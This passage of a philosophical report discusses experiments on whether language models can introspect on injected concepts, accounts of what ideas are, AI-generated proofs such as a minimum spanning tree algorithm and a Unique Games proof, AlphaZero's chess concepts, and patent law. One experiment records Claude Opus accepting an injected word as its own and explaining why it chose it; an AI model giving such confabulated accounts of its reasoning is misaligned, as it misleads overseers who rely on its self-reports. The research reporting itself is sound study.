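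Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. In failed trials, the injected concept often still affected the output. After an injection of "ocean", Opus wrote that it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When the injection was too strong, models rambled about the concept or wrote nonsense.

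An injection might simply make a model more likely to say yes. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) argues that yes-or-no questions about detection can confound results. Lindsey checked for a general bias by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Opus didn't say yes more often. Opus also did about as well when told it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it probably wasn't claiming to detect a concept just to have an excuse to mention it.

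Results on other models vary widely. The Gemma figures in the table come from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and the Llama figures come from the forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*.

| Model | Success with an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | noticed and named about 20% | 0 of 100 |
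| Gemma 3 27B | noticed 10.8%, noticed and named 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its tendency to refuse removed | noticed 63.8%, noticed and named 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before chat training | noticed about 40% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | noticed and named 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |

The fourth row shows why false alarms matter. Before its chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports gave no information about whether an injection was present. In another open model, OLMo, Macar and colleagues traced the ability to tell the difference to a stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on good answers alone did not produce it.

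They also found part of the mechanism in Gemma. By default, certain features in its later layers push it towards answering "No". An injected vector activates features in earlier layers that suppress these "No" features. Which earlier features it activates depends on the vector. Naming the concept relies largely on other mechanisms in later layers, so Gemma can detect that something is unusual without identifying it. Similarly, when Lindsey injected meaningless vectors into Opus, it sometimes reported an injection and then named an apparently arbitrary word, such as "Pennsylvania".

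This makes the ability less like Anna's knowledge of her word than it first seems. Detecting an injection is more like noticing that something is out of place in one's mind, which is not how Anna finds "lantern". The ability may therefore give a model little knowledge of thoughts that arise in the normal way. When Lindsey asked Opus only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept.

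The Jacobian lens experiment tests whether a model can name an injected concept without testing whether it can detect one. The researchers wrote the beginning of Sonnet 4.5's answer, which claimed to have detected a thought, and left the model to say what the thought was about. With no injection, its most likely answer was "elephant", and the lens showed "elephant" while the model was still reading the question. The researchers then injected the lens's vector for another concept into the activations for the question. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials. After an injection of "lightning", it named lightning only when it had to say what the thought was about. Since the model could not deny having detected anything, the experiment has no false-alarm rate. It shows that a model's report can depend on its earlier activations, but the model may be turning a state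 directly into a word, which Lindsey's fourth condition excludes.

A model's denials are weak evidence too. In *Latent Introspection*, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier activations. Yet the logit lens showed clear signs of the injection in the model's middle layers, though these signs faded towards the end of the network. When the prompt explained how a model might introspect, the model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. According to the forum post *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vague, poetic and even incorrect explanations had similar effects. A researcher using the lens could therefore learn more about the model's state than its usual answer revealed.

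Training can make models far more reliable at detecting injected concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion weights improved from 0.4% to 85% on concepts that were not in its training, with no false alarms in 60 trials. It could even report a concept that researchers had injected at a single token. This shows that a network can learn to report some of its states, but its trainers had to know which states they had injected.

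In Lindsey's most relevant experiment for the lantern game, the researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it, without mentioning injected thoughts. Opus normally called the word an accident. But if they had also added the vector for "bread" to its activations just before the word, Opus tended to accept the word as its own and explain why it had said it. The text was the same in both cases, so Opus must have used its earlier activations to judge what it had intended.

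Opus was also wrong, because it had not chosen the word. People make similar mistakes. Dehaene and Naccache cite research on choice blindness, in which people given a photograph they did not choose often explain why they chose it. They also note that when a language model adds two numbers, its explanation has little to do with how it actually did so.

### How much introspection requires

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan propose a "lightweight" account in which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. When a model describes how it wrote a poem, it may claim to have revised the lines or read them aloud because people describe writing poems that way, and Comsa and Shanahan don't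 count this as introspection. But when a model writes a short passage and correctly infers from how wild it is that its temperature setting is high, they count this as a minimal case of introspection.

Song, Hu, Mahowald and the philosopher Harvey Lederman reply in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that anyone could have read the passage and drawn the same conclusion. They think a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models' reports about temperature depended heavily on whether the prompt asked for a sensible or a crazy sentence, and models judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

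Comsa and Shanahan could answer that people also learn about themselves from what they say and do. Anna may not realise she is annoyed until she hears her own tone of voice, and it would be strange to deny that she has learned something about her state of mind. Their account helps separate reports that depend on a model's states from reports that merely imitate people. It helps less in deciding whether those states are private, since a user who reads the model's output can learn as much from it as the model can.

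The stricter account also needs to specify who the third party is. When Opus correctly names an injected concept, it does better than a user who has only the conversation, because nothing in the text so far points to that concept. But it does much worse than a developer who has the weights, the system prompt and a record of the activations. An injection makes the activations differ from F(W, s, x), so the developer can compute F(W, s, x) and compare it with the record. Apart from rounding errors, this would reveal every injection, and it would take about as much computation as running the model once more. Opus therefore has some privileged access relative to its users, but apparently none relative to Anthropic.

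### Which kinds of privacy survive

If a model's internal states have content, some of that content is unexpressed no matter who can read the activations. Whether it is also inaccessible depends on the person. A user usually can't reach it, while a developer can recompute the activations but may fail to interpret them. The evidence that models have privileged access to their own states is weaker. It comes mostly from experiments in which researchers insert artificial states into models, and the models often fail to detect them.

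No experiment has found content in a model that is private in principle, and if such privacy requires experience, it is hard to see how an experiment could find it. Dr Lauben's special way of thinking of himself raises a separate problem. Suppose two copies of a chatbot run the same conversation on different computers, and both write "I chose lantern." If "I" expressed a thought that only its thinker could grasp, the two copies would have different thoughts. Yet their activations would all match, so the thoughts could differ only in which copy was thinking them. Each thought would belong to one copy alone, but nothing would be hidden from an engineer, who could still find out that the copy had chosen "lantern".

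## Where a new idea exists before anyone writes it down

An engineer who finds the word "lantern" in a model's activations learns about the model but nothing new about lanterns, because people used the word long before any chatbot did. Machines now also produce proofs, designs and chess plans that nobody had thought of. People who study such a proof get an idea from it, which raises the question of whether the machine had that idea first. The answer depends on both what happens inside the machine and what an idea is.

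### What an idea is

In *An Ontology of Ideas* (2015), the philosophers Wesley Cray and Timothy Schroeder set four criteria for an account of ideas. They argue that people create ideas, so an idea begins at some time, and that many people can have the same idea. Ideas also have causes and effects, as when an idea for a bridge leads people to build it. Finally, ideas can evolve. The plan for a novel can change a good deal while its author works on it and still be the same plan.

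Propositions, the things that people believe and that sentences state, fit these criteria poorly. Philosophers usually take propositions to be timeless, so nobody creates them and they have no effects. They cannot change either, because a proposition with different content would be a different proposition. Propositions are also true or false, which an idea for a chair is not.

Treating an idea as a single mental state raises other problems. Suppose Anna thinks of a lantern that folds flat. Her mental state begins at a particular time and makes her reach for a pencil, but nobody else can have that particular state, and it will not outlive her. Cray and Schroeder therefore propose that an idea is a system of causally related mental states of the same type. When Anna tells her brother about the lantern, her state causes one of the same type in him. Both states then belong to one idea, which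 can survive her if he remembers it.

The causal condition matters when people think alike independently. Historians now generally agree that Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently. On Cray and Schroeder's account, they had two ideas of the same type. A shared influence can't be enough to make them one idea. Both men had studied Descartes's geometry, and if that were enough, hardly any two European mathematicians of their time would have had separate ideas.

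The account has more trouble explaining how ideas evolve. Suppose Anna's brother adds a solar panel to the lantern, and a friend of his then makes a version that doesn't fold. Each person's state caused the next, but the friend's solar lamp has little in common with what Anna thought of. If the type is broad enough to cover all three states, a great many inventions will count as the same idea, but if it is narrow, ideas can hardly evolve at all.

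### Discovered or made

Frege held that thoughts exist whether or not anyone thinks them, and some philosophers say the same of the concepts that thoughts are made of. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, call this the Semantic View, which treats concepts as abstract objects. They contrast it with the Psychological View, which treats concepts as mental representations.

Defenders of the Semantic View say that the names "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" have different senses, which explains how someone can believe that Orwell wrote *1984* and deny that Blair did, although they were the same man. Margolis and Laurence think that mental representations can explain this without abstract senses. They also reject Frege's argument that mental representations are too subjective for people to share, since different people can have tokens of the same type. Cray and Schroeder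 need this reply to Frege because their account requires different people to have states of the same type.

If ideas are abstract objects, nobody creates them. A machine that finds a proof has found something that always existed, and the only question is who or what found it first. This view is more attractive for mathematics than for folding lanterns, because a theorem does seem to be true before anyone proves it. But a theorem is different from an idea for proving it, and one theorem can have several proofs that rest on different ideas. Someone who thinks ideas are abstract can reply that all those proofs always existed too. On that view, however, so did every failed or pointless proof. To explain why this proof was found and not another, they have to describe what happened in some mind or machine, as their opponents do.

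A similar claim about language models is that a new proof was in the weights before anyone asked for it, since the weights determine how likely the model is to produce any given text. Margolis and Laurence mention a calculation by the psychologist George Miller that helps to show what is wrong with this. If a speaker has ten words to choose from, on average, at each point in a twenty-word sentence, the number of possible sentences is

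10²⁰

while a brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons. People can understand so many sentences because they combine a limited stock of concepts according to rules, and they actually think only a tiny fraction of the thoughts this makes possible. It would be strange to say that Anna already has all the others. For the same reason, the fact that a model could produce a proof doesn't show that it already holds the idea behind it.

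### Where a machine's proof might begin

If ideas do have beginnings, the idea behind a machine's proof might begin in the activations, in the model's working text, or in the first person who understands the proof. The views described earlier in the report give different answers:

| View | Where the idea begins |
|---|---|
| Only conscious subjects have content of their own (Searle, phenomenal theorists) | In the first person who understands the proof, unless the machine is conscious |
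| Words mean nothing without a speaker's intentions (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | In the first person who interprets the text |
| A text can have meaning although the chatbot has no mental states (Stone and Stojnić) | In the first person who understands the proof, though the text stated it earlier |
| A state has content because of what it tracks and does (representational realists) | In the activations, if a state there carries the idea and guides what the model writes |
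| Having a thought means being best interpreted as having it (Dennett) | In the system as a whole, once it can use the idea, though there may be no exact moment |
| Thoughts are timeless (Frege) | Nowhere, since thinkers only grasp it |

The realists' answer is hard to apply to a long proof. A standard transformer has to write down intermediate results, so its activations may never contain the whole proof at once, much as a novelist never has every sentence of a novel in mind. But they could contain a single main idea, such as building a structure out of smaller copies of itself.

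Researchers could look for such an idea the way they looked for planned rhymes, by searching for a state that corresponds to the construction and occurs before the model first writes about it. If changing that state led the model to try a different construction, the idea would have existed in the activations before the text. If they found no such state, the idea might have taken shape during the writing, with randomly sampled tokens helping to determine where the argument went. Clark and Chalmers could then say that the idea began in the activations and the text together, as Otto's belief depends on both his brain and his notebook.

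### A cheaper way to find the cheapest network

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. The Czech mathematician Otakar Borůvka published on the problem in 1926. Until recently, the fastest known algorithm that made no random choices took time proportional to

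n · α(n)

Here n is the size of the network, and the factor α(n) grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network people could build. Computer scientists had tried for decades to remove this factor, and Khanna, Putterman and Song did so in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (November 2026).

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers then checked the work carefully before simplifying and clarifying it.

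Many people had already thought such an algorithm might exist, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years looking for one. Only the method was new in November, and its authors say it originated in Astra's run, before any of them understood it. A representational realist could agree, but the authors' statement gives no evidence about whether the method was in the activations before it was in the text.

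Searle would say that Astra only produced symbols, and that one of the authors had the idea when reading them. Things often prompt ideas without having any, as a falling apple supposedly did for Newton. But Astra, unlike the apple, produced an argument that the authors could check. Searle could reply that the argument's meaning came from the people who wrote the training text. This is convincing when a chatbot repeats that Paris is the capital of France, because many of those people believed it. It is less convincing here because, if the method was new, none of them had combined the concepts they supplied in this way.

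Cray and Schroeder's account is compatible with either answer. If some of Astra's states count as mental, the idea began in those states, spread to the authors and evolved as they simplified it. If none do, the causal chain is the same but the idea begins later in it. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), from the same month, already cites the algorithm, so the idea has probably spread further.

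Other researchers describe a more even division of labour. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) says that its authors developed the ideas behind two of its theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra". If each message changed a half-formed thought in the one before, even the people involved may be unable to tell where those ideas began. Such statements are useful evidence of who did what, but much weaker evidence about what was inside the model, which the researchers had no way to observe.

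### Two proofs on one day

On the day Khanna, Putterman and Song posted their paper, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any polynomial in n. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of

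exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3)))

and OpenAI's has the exponent 5/4 in place of 4/3. Ω means "at least some constant multiple of" for large n. Aaronson had the impression that the techniques were similar. Both proofs seem to compress something and then use diagonalisation, an old method of constructing an object that differs from everything on a list.

If neither system drew on the other's work, this case resembles that of Newton and Leibniz, and Cray and Schroeder would count two ideas. Whether the ideas were of the same type depends on how similar the techniques prove to be.

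Two runs of one model would be harder to classify. Suppose two users separately ask Astra for a fast spanning tree algorithm and get the same method. Neither run influenced the other, but both used the same weights. If the weights already contained the method, the runs would be like two occasions on which Anna remembers her folding lantern. If the weights contained only general skills and knowledge, the runs would be more like two students of one teacher independently solving the same problem.

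### A proof that nobody understood

Subhash Khot's 2002 Unique Games Conjecture implies that for many problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network in two, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is as hard as solving the most famous difficult problems in computing. OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof came with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks every step mechanically. A day after the release, he thought that no human had yet understood the proof or almost any of the hundreds of other results released with it.

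Moshkovitz, who had been working towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson that this one "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code is a way of rewriting information with enough redundancy that you can check whether it was written correctly by looking at a few places. Moshkovitz recognised that the new code was different from the "long code" and the "short code" that specialists already knew. She described it as a "crazy recursive construction", meaning that it is built up from versions of itself.

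For a time, then, there was a correct written proof although perhaps nobody had the idea behind it. It is hard to call such a proof only noise, as Locke called words without ideas behind them, when every step has passed a check. A phenomenal theorist can give the better answer that the symbols have meaning because mathematicians defined them. This accounts for each line of the proof, but less easily for the reason the new code works, since that reason may not be stated in any one line.

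Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she thought it impossible to read without AI. She asked Astra what the test on the new code guarantees. Such a guarantee covers how reliably the test accepts correct encodings (completeness) and what must be true of anything it often accepts (soundness). Astra answered by combining claims from all over the paper. If both the run that produced the proof and the run that explained it had mental states of the right type, one idea passed from machine to machine through the text before reaching a person. If neither did, the idea began with Moshkovitz or some other reader.

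Either way, the idea may have no exact starting date. Moshkovitz could already say that the code was recursive while much of the paper still made no sense to her. If the idea began with a human reader, it began gradually, as calculus probably did for Newton. Moshkovitz also suspects there may be another proof with a more natural code, which would prove the same theorem with a different idea.

The proof also disrupted the work of Dor Minzer, a mathematician at MIT, and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang. A few months earlier, they had used a new code of their own to prove a weaker result, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, but they had not finished writing it up. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Minzer heard on 11 September that OpenAI might soon announce a proof of the full conjecture. Three days later, the team posted 95 pages, with a note that the mathematics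 was complete but the presentation was not what they would have liked. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) also covered the race.

The team's idea had existed for months without a public paper, which is no reason to doubt that they had it. They hurried because mathematicians mostly credit whoever publishes first. This custom works well enough without anyone finding out where an idea began. If it also governs credit for machine-generated proofs, the credit won't show whether the machine had the idea either.

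### Chess concepts without words

AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, produces no text, so its ideas cannot begin in writing. It learned by playing against itself, without any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore how the game might continue. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked in the network for concepts that people did not have, then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players.

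They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which has to be useful for some task and free of irrelevant information. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find one, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero prefers in some position with continuations that its search rejected, and look for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

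Here z⁺ₜ is the activation t steps into the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same step of a rejected one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the rejected one at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and making it small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. The researchers reverse the inequality for concepts that a plan is meant to avoid, such as the loss of a piece.

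The researchers wanted difficult ideas, so they used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of the program that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. To rule out general improvement, they compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

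The researchers also filtered the concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for the human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. In the layer they focused on, the activations for AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the human positions were slightly more varied.

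This measures what people know only indirectly. All the activations came from AlphaZero's network, and a grandmaster might understand an idea that seldom comes up in play. The players' reactions are better evidence. They called some moves "something new" and "not natural".

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's move for each puzzle and the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

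| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

These percentages fit twelve puzzles per stage for three of the players and sixteen for the fourth. If so, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before. No comparison group of grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, as the earlier version of the program had done. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the last stage. But the players may have learned more than their scores show, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

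One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn attack, then retreated to that square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the opposing king, which in one continuation justified giving up the queen. The grandmaster called the detour "clever" and explained that the advanced pawn would be a target later. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept at first, and two of four afterwards.

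Another concept involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero prioritize familiar considerations differently. Players learn early to get their king to safety, for example, but AlphaZero was not taught this. Much of the novelty may therefore be in how the program combines ideas that players already have. The researchers found strong links between the bishop concept and known ones such as space.

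It is still unclear whether the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concept or formed one of their own. A move applies an idea without stating it, and a few examples can fit many ideas, just as pointing at a pencil fits many meanings of "tove". The grandmasters could learn from so few examples because they already knew a great deal about chess. Choosing the same moves as AlphaZero in new positions is some evidence that they learned its concept, but GPT-2's handling of repeated names shows that two systems can reach the same answer for different reasons.

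A representational realist would also ask whether AlphaZero uses the concepts. The researchers strengthened the vectors for known strategic concepts and found that the program got better at puzzles about them. This is the right kind of evidence, and the same result for the new concepts would strongly suggest that AlphaZero held an idea before anyone could put it into words. Searle would say that the grandmasters had the idea first and learned it by studying AlphaZero's play, as an engineer might get an idea for a wing by studying birds. But the researchers used the network's activations to pick out these examples, rather than just watching games, so something inside the program was already grouping positions that no player had grouped.

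### Copyright and patents

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea and leaves the idea itself free for others to use. The law makes this distinction even though philosophers disagree about what an idea is. The US Supreme Court applied the rule in *Baker v. Selden* (1879), holding that copyright in a book explaining a bookkeeping system gave its owner no exclusive right to the system. Congress later put the rule into the Copyright Act, which denies protection to ideas, methods and discoveries however an author describes them.

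Anyone may therefore use Khanna, Putterman and Song's method or explain it in their own words, though copying out their paper could infringe copyright. Courts deciding copyright cases ask who wrote the text, but seldom need to know where an idea began. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture that he said his system had made by itself.

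Under US patent law, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", which can happen before anyone builds or tests anything. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the court held that a drug company's scientists had conceived the use of AZT against HIV before they learned from outside tests that it was effective.

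A person can therefore conceive an invention privately. But courts will not rely on the inventor's word alone, and they look for other evidence, such as a dated notebook or a colleague who heard about the idea at the time. Anna could conceive her folding lantern without telling anyone, though she might have trouble proving it.

Thaler also applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light, and named his system DABUS as the sole inventor of both. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), another US appeals court ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court took to mean a human being. The court did not decide whether anything in DABUS amounted to conception, so the ruling is not evidence that machines lack ideas. It also did not rule on inventions that people make with a machine's help.

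The US Patent and Trademark Office addressed those inventions in guidance from November 2025. Under its 2024 guidance, a person had to have contributed significantly to the invention, according to a test that courts had developed for joint inventors. The office withdrew this approach in 2025, reasoning that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. It now treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and considers only whether a person conceived the invention under the ordinary definition of conception.

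This is easy to apply when an engineer has a design in mind and uses a model to work out details. It is harder if the engineer asks for a better lantern, gets a complete design that nobody had thought of, and only checks that it works. After reading the design, the engineer has a definite idea of the whole invention. But a person who gets a complete design from someone else is not its inventor, because the other person conceived it. If nobody else conceived the lantern, a court could say that the engineer did by being the first to understand it, which is close to Searle's answer. Or it could say that reading a finished design is never conception, whoever or whatever produced it. The lantern would then have no legal inventor, and nobody could validly patent it.
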